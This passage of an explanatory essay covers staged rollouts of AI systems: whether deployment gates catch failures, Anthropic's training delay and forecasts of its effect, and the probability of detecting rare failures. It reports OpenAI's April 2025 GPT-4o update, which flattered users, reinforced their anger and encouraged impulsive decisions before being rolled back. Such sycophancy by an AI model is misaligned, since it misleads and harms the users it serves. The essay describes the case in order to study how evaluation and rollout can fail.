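Will Falk, a healthcare consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit covered systems from 2024 and that "Every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Newer scribes may well make fewer mistakes, and a doctor who reads the notes carefully will catch some of them. But neither point explains why vendors passed without the required documents. A company can check its own gates by counting how many projects it has stopped or sent back at each one. If all 30 projects that reached a gate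 went straight through, the gate probably isn't testing much.

AI developers also weigh delay against risk before a model reaches any customer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to "slow down enough" to get through the current period safely. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only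 two to three days, since other research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable, a promise that Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls inadequate. By the AI Futures Project's highly uncertain estimates, repeating this wait for every new model would do more than the training delay, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four (Lifland, 2026).

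### How well staging works

Staging limits the damage from common failures but can miss rare ones. If the agent fails seriously on 1% of complaints, a month at a 5% share produces about five failures, compared with 100 at full deployment. There is a 99% chance of at least one, so the retailer will probably find the problem before expanding the rollout. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of even one failure that month is only 39%, so the agent may well pass the gate and then cause ten a month at full deployment.

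A small trial also fails if nobody measures the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and released the update to everyone over two days.

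By that Sunday, three days after the release began, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model, which was flattering people, reinforcing their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call" and has promised to block future launches over doubts about a model's behavior, even when the measurements look good.

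Users' approval was a poor test because people often like flattery. The case is better evidence for keeping the old version ready than for running small trials, since OpenAI's small trial did not reveal the problem. Nothing in the company's account suggests that a deadline was to blame.

No controlled trial appears to have compared staged AI rollouts with immediate ones. Comparing companies that stage their rollouts with companies that don't would be misleading, because those that do probably also test more and train their staff better. A chain with 60 branches could run a fairer test on a low-risk tool, such as one that answers questions about stock. It would randomly assign 30 branches to a staged rollout and 30 to an immediate one, then compare serious errors, staff time and lost savings over a year. The trial would provide little evidence about rare disasters, because there might be none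 at the 60 branches during that year.
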